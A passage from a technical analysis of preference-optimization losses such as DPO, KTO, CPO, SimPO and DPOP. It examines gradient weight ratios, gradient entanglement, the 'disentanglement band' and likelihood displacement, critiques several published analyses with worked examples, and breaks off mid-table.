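Yuan and colleagues list KTO as a margin-based loss, while Chen and colleagues list it as a disentangled one. Both are right by their own definitions, because the margin form allows $\ell$ to be the identity function. The loss is then $h_w(z_w)-h_l(z_l)$, which has a separate term for each response. Any separable loss, including DIL-BCE and DDRO, can be written this way, so the margin form alone does not distinguish margin-based losses from disentangled ones.

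A more useful test is whether the chosen weight changes when only the rejected response's log-probability changes. It does in DPO, where making the rejected response less likely increases the margin and shrinks both weights, even if the chosen response's log-probability stays the same. The chosen weight has no such dependence in KTO, DIL-BCE or DDRO. By this test, a loss is separable when $\partial^2\mathcal{L}/\partial z_w\partial z_l=0$, which for the margin form means that $\ell$ is a straight line.

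KTO is separable by this test, but its weights depend on whose formula one uses. Chen and colleagues leave out $\beta$ and KTO's reference point, a baseline for each response's log-ratio. Yuan and colleagues include both, although the KTO and IPO rows of their table have signs that would train the model in the wrong direction. Both papers use a plain sigmoid, while *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses the logarithm of a sigmoid. With $\beta=1$, equal coefficients of 1 and a reference point of zero, that version is identical to DIL-BCE, including its stronger push when a chosen response becomes less likely. A classification by weights therefore has to specify the exact formula, which for practical use is the one in the training code.

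KTO and DDRO also accept data in which the good and bad responses answer different prompts. Such data has no pairs, so it has no weight ratio for each pair. The formulas still give each response's weight, but the two gradients in a step may come from unrelated prompts.

Separability and the weight ratio are distinct properties of a loss. For example, the loss $-\tfrac12\Delta$ depends only on the relative margin, but it is separable because it equals $-\tfrac12\Delta_w+\tfrac12\Delta_l$. Its weights are always equal, as in DPO. CPO is not separable, and its ratio is never 1. Even under a separable loss, the two responses can affect each other because they share the network's parameters. Chen and colleagues report that DDRO, which is separable, failed to both suppress the rejected response and preserve the chosen one when they used it to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

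### Losses that do not stay in one class

DPOP illustrates a further difficulty, because its class depends on how training is going. Its loss is DPO's with a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so DPOP has the same weights as DPO. Once the chosen response drops below its reference probability, the penalty adds $\lambda\sigma(-u)$ to the chosen weight. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight rises from 1 to 11. A batch may therefore contain some pairs with a ratio of 1 and others with a ratio of 11.

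DPOP's extra push also differs from CPO's because it is inside the sigmoid. It fades with the rest of the loss as the model separates the pair, so the ratio stays at 11. CPO's SFT term never fades, so its ratio keeps climbing. The two losses therefore protect the chosen response at different times and by different amounts, though a survey could reasonably put both under "protects the chosen response".

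IPO's class depends on the implementation. The original loss uses the log-probability of the whole response, so its ratio is always 1. Yuan and colleagues point out that TRL, a widely used training library, divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, which IPO's creators later said works better. This version has the same ratio as SimPO, $T_l/T_w$, so a developer who trains with TRL gets a loss from a different class than the one in the IPO paper.

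Some losses depend on more than the two total log-probabilities. TI-DPO gives each token its own importance weight, and TDPO adds a token-by-token measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. Chen and colleagues fit both into the scheme by redefining the quantity whose gradient they take. Both losses then put equal weights on the two gradients, as DPO does, but the gradients themselves are different. Two losses with identical weights can therefore produce updates in different directions if they treat tokens differently.

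### Beta and the size of the update

At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, both of DPO's weights are 0.05 and both of IPO's are 10. The ratio between the two weights is 1 for each loss, but IPO's first gradient is 200 times as long. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 widens the gap, because it cuts DPO's starting weights to 0.005 and raises IPO's to 100.

In DPO, $\beta$ appears twice in the weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The factor in front scales the update, and the one inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the relative margin $\Delta$ grows. With $\beta=0.1$, each weight starts at 0.05 and falls only to about 0.012 when the margin reaches 20. With $\beta=0.5$, each weight starts at 0.25 and falls to about 0.00002 at the same margin.

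Kruzhilov measured the first effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The average size of the first gradient, divided by $\beta$, stayed constant to within about 2% as $\beta$ varied over a twentyfold range. The formula predicts this because every pair has a relative margin of zero before training, so each weight is $\beta/2$.

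The measurements also show an exception to the usual advice that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. Kruzhilov found that the KL divergence from the reference model (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) was 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, but that the model hardly moved at values of $\beta$ below 0.002.

He explains this with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once its weight falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ gives the final relative margin:

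$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the starting weight is too small and training makes no progress. The final margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and declines as $\beta$ increases further, so the usual advice is correct only beyond that peak. A wider sweep of $\beta$ values had roughly the predicted shape, but Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same sweep, and $\tau$ represents several factors, including noise and the length of training. AdamW partly hides the effect by rescaling the steps, but he saw the same lack of progress under AdamW when $\beta$ was very small.

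A developer can offset a constant factor in both weights by changing the learning rate. But two settings with similar loss curves can produce different models. Kruzhilov ran DPO on UltraFeedback with $\beta=0.01$, and again with $\beta=0.02$ and half the learning rate. Both runs had a weight ratio of 1 at every step, and their validation losses were almost identical. Yet their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

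Changing the learning rate cannot offset a factor that differs from pair to pair, because a training step usually averages over many pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Removing that factor leaves the weight ratio at 1 for every pair but makes all pairs count equally, however well the model already separates them. Kruzhilov reaches nearly the same loss, $-\tfrac12\Delta$, by dividing DPO's loss by $\beta$, removing a constant and letting $\beta$ go to zero. He found it less stable than the versions with a positive $\beta$. The stable and unstable versions have the same weight ratio, so a classification that uses only the ratio would not distinguish them.

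### Slopes by probability and by log-probability

The weights in the tables are slopes of the loss with respect to log-probability. Two earlier analyses of DPO use slopes with respect to probability and conclude instead that DPO pushes rejected responses down much harder than it pushes chosen ones up.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, write the DPO loss in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses divided by their probabilities under the reference model. Ignoring signs, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times the slope with respect to $x_2$. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, use the probabilities $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ directly, so the slope with respect to $\pi_w$ is $\pi_l/\pi_w$ times the slope with respect to $\pi_l$. Both calculations are correct, and both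 papers infer from them that DPO concentrates increasingly on the rejected response as the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

The inference fails because the slopes depend on the choice of coordinates. Take a pair at the start of DPO training, with $\beta=0.1$, a chosen probability of 0.4 and a rejected probability of 0.1:

| Slope of the DPO loss with respect to | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected |
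|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability ÷ reference probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

(The table omits signs.) By Yan and colleagues' measure, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response. By Feng and colleagues' measure, it is equally sensitive to both. Yet the loss, the model and the pair are the same in every row, and so is the training step. The chain rule multiplies each slope by the gradient of the quantity it refers to, and the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. For the rejected response,

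$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_l}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_l=\frac{d_l}{\pi_l}\times\pi_l\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_l=d_l\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_l.$$

In the example, the rejected response's slope of 0.5 times the factor of 0.1 in its gradient gives 0.05 again. The chosen response's slope of 0.125 times its factor of 0.4 also gives 0.05. A smaller probability makes the slope larger and the gradient smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly.

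The cancellation matters most for long responses, whose probabilities are tiny. If a chosen response has a log-probability of −100 and a rejected one −110, the loss's slopes with respect to the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000, but the parameter update still weights the two log-probability gradients equally.

Feng and colleagues plot the slopes as arrows over a square, with $x_1$ on one axis and $x_2$ on the other. Where $x_2$ is very small, the arrows point steeply towards lower $x_2$, and the authors conclude that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one. The arrows show how the two probabilities would move if gradient descent changed them directly, but it changes them only through the network's parameters.

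The result can be very different in a model that predicts a single token from three options and has the three logits as its parameters. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen token, 0.1 for the rejected token and 0.5 for the other. A DPO step raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected logit by the same small amount, $s$, and leaves the third alone. After the softmax, the chosen probability rises by about 0.28$s$ and the rejected one falls by about 0.13$s$. The chosen probability moves about twice as fast, although the loss's slope with respect to it is only a quarter as large. In this model, whenever the chosen token is the more likely of the two, its probability changes by at least as much as the rejected one's, which is the reverse of what the arrows suggest. The log-probabilities change by 0.28$s$/0.4 = 0.7$s$ for the chosen token and −0.13$s$/0.1 = −1.3$s$ for the rejected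 one, so which response moves faster again depends on the measure.

Log-probabilities are the more practical coordinates, because training code computes them directly and their slopes stay at a readable size for long responses. But choosing them is still a convention. If we measure SimPO by average log-probability per token instead, its weight ratio is 1 regardless of the responses' lengths. A weight ratio predicts a change in the model only when combined with the gradients of the same coordinates.

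### What remains of the two analyses

Yan and colleagues named three "3D-properties" of DPO: a *drastic drop* in the rejected response's likelihood, a *degradation* in which DPO only suppresses rejected responses and no longer influences chosen ones, and a *dispersion* of probability to responses outside the data. They derive the degradation by showing that as the rejected probability goes to zero, the chosen slope vanishes and the rejected slope grows without limit.

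Half of that result holds in log-probabilities. DPO's weight on the chosen response does shrink as the rejected response becomes very unlikely, but its weight on the rejected response shrinks at the same rate, since both weights are $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. They also shrink slowly. With $\beta=0.1$ and a large margin, the rejected probability has to fall by a factor of ten billion for the weights to fall by a factor of ten.

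The unlimited growth comes from dividing by a shrinking probability. Yan and colleagues' derivation requires $\beta$ to be less than 1, but nothing special happens to the parameter update at $\beta = 1$. They find a similar threshold for SimPO, where the rejected slope goes to infinity if $\beta$ is smaller than the number of tokens in the rejected response and to zero if it is larger. SimPO's actual weights go to zero in both cases. In an appendix, they calculate the gradients for individual tokens and find that those from the chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale. They argue that the imbalance still matters once the tokens combine into whole responses, but the cancellation also holds for whole responses.

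The same problem affects Yan and colleagues' comparison with reward models. They show that the loss for training a reward model has equal and opposite slopes, and conclude that reward models avoid the 3D-properties. But they take those slopes with respect to the reward, and DPO's slopes with respect to its own implicit reward, $\beta\Delta_w$ or $\beta\Delta_l$, are equal and opposite too. They did observe steadier accuracy when training a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model as a reward model than when training it with DPO, and PPO outscored DPO on six of seven measures of poem and slogan writing. Those results need another explanation, such as PPO's use of fresh responses.

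Any account of DPO also has to explain the effects seen in their experiments. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it as the probability of the rejected responses approached zero and that of unseen responses rose. The weights on the two gradients were equal throughout, so unequal weights cannot be the cause. Interference between gradients is a more likely cause, because the toy model is a small neural network that uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses.

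In a test on mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues compared pairs written by the model being trained ("on-policy") with pairs from elsewhere ("off-policy"). The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks:

| Model | Before DPO | Both responses on-policy | Both responses off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 32.2% | 37.1% | 26.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | 44.5% | 47.5% | 46.6% |

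The "on-policy" responses for the 13-billion-parameter model came from a larger model in the same family, trained on similar data. Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-policy rejected responses starting with a higher probability, which delays the growth of their slope. But DPO's weights start at $\beta/2$ for every pair, however likely its responses are. The source of the responses must therefore matter through their gradients or content rather than through the weights.

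Both papers also give an explanation that concerns the overlap between the two gradients and does not depend on the coordinates. Feng and colleagues remark informally that when the two responses are nearly the same, the push against the rejected one partly cancels the push for the chosen one. Yan and colleagues say that the chosen response is likely to fall along with the rejected one because the two often share tokens and patterns.

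Feng and colleagues also conclude that DPO is sensitive to the quality of the supervised fine-tuning before it, because a model's starting point in their vector field determines which arrows it follows. They drew the field with both reference probabilities set to 1, which they describe as simulating the absence of a reference model. The starting probabilities affect the weights in a loss without a reference model, such as CPO, but not in DPO, because every pair in DPO starts with a relative margin of zero. Fine-tuning may still affect DPO by changing the gradients, but the arrows are not evidence of that.

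Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, build on Feng and colleagues' result to explain why DPO makes models wordy. A longer response usually has a lower probability, so the slope with respect to its probability is larger, and they infer that DPO favours long chosen responses. But the factor of probability in the gradient cancels this effect too. Their remedy, LD-DPO, reduces the contribution of the longer response's tokens beyond the length of the shorter one, and in their experiments it made answers 10–40% shorter than DPO did. It can work for the simpler reason that the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so extra tokens add to the gradient even when the weights are equal, and LD-DPO reduces what they add.

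## When chosen and rejected probabilities move together

The weight ratio sets the direction of a training step, but the step's effect on the two responses also depends on their gradients. Yuan and colleagues derived a condition on the weights and gradients under which a step raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Chen and colleagues turned that condition into a range of weight ratios that researchers can measure during training.

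### The change in each log-probability

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, $z_w$ and $z_l$. When the parameters change slightly, a log-probability changes by about the inner product of its gradient with the parameter change. A training step changes the parameters by $\eta(d_wg_w-d_lg_l)$, so

$$z_w^{\text{new}}-z_w\approx\eta\big(d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),$$

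$$z_l^{\text{new}}-z_l\approx\eta\big(d_w\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-d_l\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and $\|g\|$ is the norm (length) of a gradient $g$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In the first equation, the chosen response's own gradient always raises its log-probability. The second term comes from lowering the rejected response's log-probability, and it also lowers the chosen response's whenever the inner product is positive. Likewise, the rejected response's own gradient lowers its log-probability, while the chosen response's gradient raises it under the same condition. Yuan and colleagues call this mutual dependence *gradient entanglement*.

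They present entanglement as inherent in margin-based losses, but Chen and colleagues derive the same two equations for separable losses.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin. When both weights equal $d$, as in DPO, the change is $\eta d\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough DPO step on a pair never narrows that pair's margin, however the two log-probabilities change individually. When the weights differ, even a small step can narrow the margin.

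### The gradient condition

The signs of the two changes follow directly from the equations. The chosen response does not fall if

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_w}{d_l}\|g_w\|^2,$$

and the rejected response does not rise if

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_l}{d_w}\|g_l\|^2.$$

Yuan and colleagues call this pair of inequalities the gradient condition. Raising the weight ratio relaxes the first inequality and tightens the second, so a loss that protects the chosen response's probability makes it harder to lower the rejected response's probability.

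If only the first inequality fails, the probabilities of both responses fall, and if only the second fails, both rise. The inequalities cannot both fail while the weights are positive, because the inner product would have to exceed the product of the two lengths, which is impossible. A small step on a single pair therefore cannot lower the probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one.

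For DPO, the condition requires the inner product of the two gradients to be no larger than the smaller of their squared lengths. This is easier to interpret using the cosine similarity $\rho$, the inner product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. DPO separates the responses if $\rho$ is at most the shorter length divided by the longer one.

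Similar gradients are therefore not enough to make DPO lower the chosen response's log-probability. If the two gradients have equal lengths, DPO raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one at any cosine below 1. If one gradient is 1.5 times as long as the other and the cosine exceeds two thirds, both log-probabilities fall when the rejected gradient is longer and rise when the chosen gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer in their runs, which would explain why both log-probabilities fall so often under DPO.

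### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues rearrange the two inequalities to isolate the weight ratio. When the cosine is positive, a step avoids lowering the chosen response and raising the rejected one if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

This range is called the *disentanglement band*. When the ratio is below the band, training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one, and when it is above the band, training toward the chosen response also raises the probability of the rejected one. If the cosine is zero or negative, every positive ratio avoids both problems.

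Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5 and the cosine is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.2, and the edges of the band are 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875. With a rejected weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the equations give these changes:

| Weight ratio | Position | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the band | −0.020 | −0.105 | +0.085 |
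| 1.5 | Inside | +0.030 | −0.045 | +0.075 |
| 2 | Above | +0.080 | +0.015 | +0.065 |
| 6 | Far above | +0.480 | +0.495 | −0.015 |

DPO, with its ratio of 1, lowers the probability of both responses here. A ratio of 1.5 raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and a ratio of 2 raises both. At a ratio of 6, the rejected response rises faster than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. Above the band, where both responses rise, the chosen one rises faster only up to a ratio of 5.25 in this example, although Chen and colleagues describe it as rising faster throughout that region.

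The lengths of the gradients determine where the band lies, and their cosine $\rho$ determines how wide it is. The upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower edge, or $2|\log\rho|$ above it on a logarithmic scale. The edges differ by a factor of 4 at a cosine of 0.5, by a factor of 1.56 at 0.8, and by only 2% at 0.99. If the gradients align perfectly, the band shrinks to a single ratio at which neither response's probability changes, so no choice of weights can raise the chosen response's probability while lowering the rejected one's.

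### How the ratio moves during training

DPO's ratio stays at 1, so a DPO run can enter or leave the band only if the gradients change. For other losses, the ratio changes with the log-probabilities, which can move training towards the band or away from it. If the two gradients stay as they are in the example, the weight formulas for each loss show which direction to expect.

Like DPO, DIL-BCE starts with a ratio of 1, so at first it lowers the probabilities of both responses. But its ratio rises as they fall. The ratio enters the band once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 0.3, then settles at about 1.6, near the middle. If the ratio were above the band, where both probabilities rise, it would come back down.

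DDRO's weight on the chosen response is constant, so its ratio changes only with the rejected response. The ratio rises as the rejected response's probability falls, until it reaches the band's upper edge, where that probability stops falling. The ratio therefore tends towards this edge, where a small disturbance can push it out of the band.

CPO's ratio has no comparable tendency to move towards the band. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the ratio is never below 11. A ratio of 11 would lie inside the band in the example only if the cosine were below about 0.14.

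When real training makes a single pass through a dataset, it uses each pair once, so a pair's log-probabilities can shift before that update only through training on other pairs. The feedback in DIL-BCE and DDRO then depends on how similar the pairs are.

### Nine losses on a summarisation dataset

Yuan and colleagues compared preference losses on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass through the data, without further SFT first. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the original ones. They tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries on separate evaluation pairs.

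RRHF resembles SLiC-HF, with a target margin of zero and length-averaged log-probabilities. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) uses squared errors to pull the chosen log-probability towards a large positive constant and the rejected one towards the negative of that constant. If the constant were 1,000 and both log-probabilities were −100, SPPO's weight ratio would be about 1.2.

The table gives the overall trends for Mistral 7B and how far the gradient condition anticipated them.

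| Loss | Weight ratio | Trend | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Both fell, the rejected response further | Only if the rejected gradient is long enough |
| SimPO, IPO | $T_l/T_w$ | Both fell | Only with the lengths of the responses and gradients |
| SPPO | Slightly above 1 | Chosen rose, rejected fell | The chosen response's rise, in part |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Raised by an SFT term | Chosen rose | Yes |
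| DPOP | 1, or 501 after a fall | Chosen rose | In part |

(IPO here is the length-averaged version in the TRL library.)

The theory's clearest successes are CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. Their SFT terms make the first inequality easier to satisfy, and the chosen response's probability rose under all three. This is a weak test of the theory, because an SFT term directly rewards the chosen response and the rise was predictable from that alone. Still, the ratio distinguishes CPO from SimPO, while Liu and colleagues' survey groups them together as losses without a reference model.

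The condition allows SPPO's result but does not fully predict it. A ratio above 1 makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise and harder for the rejected response's probability to fall. The rejected response's probability still fell, as it does inside the band, but we can't tell from the ratio alone whether SPPO was inside it.

DPOP, one of the protective losses, adds protection only when a chosen response falls below its reference probability. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50, so with $\beta=0.1$ the ratio then jumps from 1 to 501. At a ratio of 1, DPOP matches DPO, which lowered the probability of chosen responses on this dataset. The formula therefore suggests that a single pair's chosen log-probability would stay near its starting value. Yuan and colleagues instead observed a steady rise, possibly because very large updates on some pairs also raised the chosen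 log-probabilities of others.

For DPO, R-DPO, SimPO and IPO, the condition allows the probabilities of both responses to fall but does not require it. Yuan and colleagues say the fall is expected under SimPO and IPO because both losses constrain only a difference, but that reasoning would explain a rise in both probabilities equally well. They also argued that SimPO should separate the responses more easily than DPO when their lengths differ greatly. The size of this advantage depends on how gradient length grows with response length. If the growth is proportional, SimPO's ratio sits in the middle of the band, but if it is slower, SimPO overcorrects.

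They make no general prediction for KTO, whose ratio depends on settings that developers tune for each dataset.

Yuan and colleagues report that, for Llama-3 8B, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step under every loss, though they don't discuss each loss separately. They report the same pattern for Mistral 7B, although the overall trends there differ. Under SPPO, the two log-probabilities moved apart over the run but still rose and fell together in the short term.

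These runs test the condition only indirectly, because it describes how a step on one pair changes that same pair, while the curves are averages over pairs outside the training data. Yuan and colleagues also plot the cosine between the gradients for these runs, but the condition depends on the gradients' lengths and the loss's weights as well.

### Measuring the band

Chen and colleagues estimated the band during training and compared it with each loss's actual ratio. They trained Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly on UltraFeedback. Computing gradients for all parameters takes a lot of compute, so their practical method computes them only for the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band had a similar width and trend to the one computed from all trainable parameters.

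The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses usually had a positive cosine, so the band had finite edges. On the smaller Pythia model, DPO and IPO repeatedly ended up below the band, and both log-probabilities fell. Both losses have a fixed ratio of 1, so the band's lower edge must have risen above 1. This means that the rejected gradient was longer than the chosen one, which is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' observation.

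CPO had a low cosine and therefore a wide band, but its ratio was often near or above the upper edge, and the probabilities of both responses tended to rise. DIL-BCE stayed inside the band, close to its centre, and only the rejected response's probability fell. Both results match what one would expect from the weight formulas if the gradients were fixed.

When DDRO failed to separate the chosen and rejected responses on Pythia-2.8B, its ratio had left the band. Chen and colleagues report that DDRO stays close to the band's boundaries on other models, which is consistent with a ratio that drifts towards the upper edge.

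The same loss also behaved differently across models. SimPO stayed fairly close to the band on Pythia-410M, with mixed results, but often fell to its lower side on Pythia-2.8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO fluctuated around the band, and the probability of the chosen response fell only gradually.

The outcome of a step therefore depends on the loss, which sets the weight ratio, and on the model and response pair, which determine the cosine and the two lengths. In the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, DPO separated the responses in the Mistral run but not in the Pythia run. The Mistral run's less similar response pairs may have lowered the cosine and widened the band enough to include a ratio of 1, but they did not measure the gradients to confirm this.

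The agreement between the band and the trajectories is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, being inside the band is equivalent to the chosen response's probability not falling and the rejected response's probability not rising. Real runs use batches, finite steps and the AdamW optimiser, so the band could have failed there. Chen and colleagues show that it remained informative under those conditions, but they mostly compare plots by eye and do not count how often the band predicted the right direction. Their reward calibration method provides a more direct test by moving the ratio towards the centre of the band.

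### Shared words after the difference

Yuan and colleagues designed another experiment to find out what makes the inner product large. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label tweets as positive or negative, and then trained it with DPO. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one. They varied only the wording around the label:

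| Version | Chosen response | Chosen log-probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | Rose |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Fell |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further |

In the single-token version, the cosine between the two gradients soon turned negative and stayed negative, as their theorem for one-token responses predicts. With a suffix, the cosine was positive, and it was higher for the longer suffix. In a fourth version, which also had shared words before the label, they compared the gradients of individual tokens. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned, some with cosines close to 1.

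A second theorem explains how words shared by both responses can lose probability. It applies to two responses that differ in one word, and treats the probabilities at each position as directly adjustable. The words before the difference have identical contexts in both responses, so their gradients cancel. The chosen word gains probability. The shared words after it have slightly different contexts in the two responses, and the theorem assumes that the model gives them higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Under that assumption, a DPO step lowers their probability in the chosen response, so more words lose probability when the shared suffix is longer.

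The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the suffix's effect, but probably not its size. Suppose the model gives a shared word a probability of 0.9 after the chosen label and 0.8 after the rejected one, with one alternative word taking the rest. In the theorem's units, the chosen response loses 0.02 at that word. If the two labels started out equally likely, it gains 1 at the label, so it would take more than 50 such words to outweigh the gain. After fine-tuning on a fixed template, GPT-2 presumably assigned the suffix higher probabilities than these, which would make each loss even smaller. Yet the chosen response fell with a suffix of only one word.

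The measured gradients did not predict the fall in the chosen response's probability either. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the short-suffix and long-suffix versions did not violate the gradient condition, under which that probability should have risen. They suggest that the steps were too large for the first-order approximation to hold closely. An adaptive optimiser such as AdamW could also make the probabilities move differently from what the condition predicts.

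Another explanation is the design of the dataset, in which "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for a happy tweet and the rejected response for an unhappy one. A training step that lowers the phrase's probability for one tweet can also lower it for others, and the condition for a single pair does not account for this effect. The experiment supports the idea that shared words align the gradients, but the condition clearly failed to predict one of its results.

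### Winning probabilities and batches of pairs

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that a DPO step makes a response more likely if its true winning probability exceeds its model-implied winning probability, and less likely if it is lower. The true winning probability is the response's average chance of beating the other responses it meets in the data, according to the Bradley-Terry model with the annotators' real scores. The model-implied winning probability is the same average with DPO's implicit rewards in place of the real scores.

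At the start of training, every implied probability is one half, because the model equals its reference. A response that truly wins 70% of its comparisons would therefore become more likely until its implied probability of winning reached 70%, and one that wins 30% would become less likely. A second version of the theorem uses the share of comparisons the response won in a finite dataset instead of the true probability.

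Most preference datasets use each response only once, so a chosen response has won its only comparison, while its implied winning probability is always below one. By the theorem, DPO should always raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. This contradicts the many runs in which the probabilities of chosen responses fall.

The contradiction comes from a step in Kim and colleagues' proof. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's log-probability and multiply it by the squared norm of that log-probability's gradient. The full chain rule also includes inner products with the gradients of every other response in the data. Omitting these terms amounts to assuming they are all zero. If the inner product is zero in Yuan and colleagues' equations, they also always raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's.

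The assumption cannot hold exactly even in a very simple model, since probabilities must sum to one. The theorem implies that responses outside the dataset keep their probability, but in the earlier example with three tokens, the third token's probability falls by about 0.15$s$ in a DPO step, although the token appears in no pair.

The comparison of winning probabilities is still useful as a statement about weights. When a response appears in several pairs, DPO's total weight on its gradient is

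$$\beta\times(\text{number of wins}-\text{sum of implied winning probabilities}).$$

Suppose a response wins one of its four comparisons. At the start of training, the model's implied probability of winning each comparison is 1/2, which gives two expected wins. With $\beta=0.1$, the total weight is 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, so DPO pushes the response's probability down overall despite its one win. The weight ratio for a single pair would not show this.

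To get from weights to changes in probability, the inner products have to come back in, including those between different pairs. For a batch, the change in the log-probability of any response $i$ is approximately

$$z_i^{\text{new}}-z_i\approx\eta\sum_j\Big(d_w^{(j)}\langle g_i,g_w^{(j)}\rangle-d_l^{(j)}\langle g_i,g_l^{(j)}\rangle\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the pairs in the batch. The response may be chosen, rejected or absent from the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same conditions as Yuan and colleagues for a single DPO pair and also considers a third response. One formula in its appendix, however, has the third response's own squared gradient length where its inner product with the chosen gradient belongs.

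Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that the other pairs in a batch can make a chosen response less likely. For each of 64 prompts, they collected a chosen response, a rejected response, an unrelated response and a lightly edited copy of the chosen one. They first took one gradient step on each pair separately, always starting from the same model. The chosen response's probability rose, the rejected one's fell and the unrelated one's barely changed. The edited copy's probability also rose, although the training pair did not include it. Then they took one step on the whole batch, and the probabilities of many chosen responses fell.

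Training on a single pair had typically moved its two responses in the intended directions, so entanglement within pairs cannot account for the fall. Kim and colleagues attribute it to interference between pairs with related meanings. The size of the step may also have contributed, because their batch update sums the gradients of all the pairs instead of averaging them. A step that large could take the model beyond the range where first-order equations are accurate, and the experiment does not separate this effect from interference.

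## Where the lost probability goes

When training makes both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, other responses must gain the lost probability. The gradient condition predicts whether the chosen response's probability will fall, but not which responses will gain. The model becomes less safe if probability moves from a refusal to a harmful answer, but little is lost if it moves to another polite refusal.

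Razin and colleagues say that likelihood displacement has occurred if training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They also apply the term to a single pair whose chosen response has become less likely. Displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they have the same meaning, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially worse. Plots of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities can't show which form has occurred, because the responses that gain probability are usually outside the dataset.

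### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested displacement in about the simplest setting possible. They took 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset whose prompts ask whether the model would make a given statement. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one-word answers to these prompts. Then they picked one prompt at random, made one token the chosen response and another the rejected one, and ran 100 steps of DPO on that pair alone. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens and reported only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

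| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen probability | Gainers with a similar meaning | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes | None |
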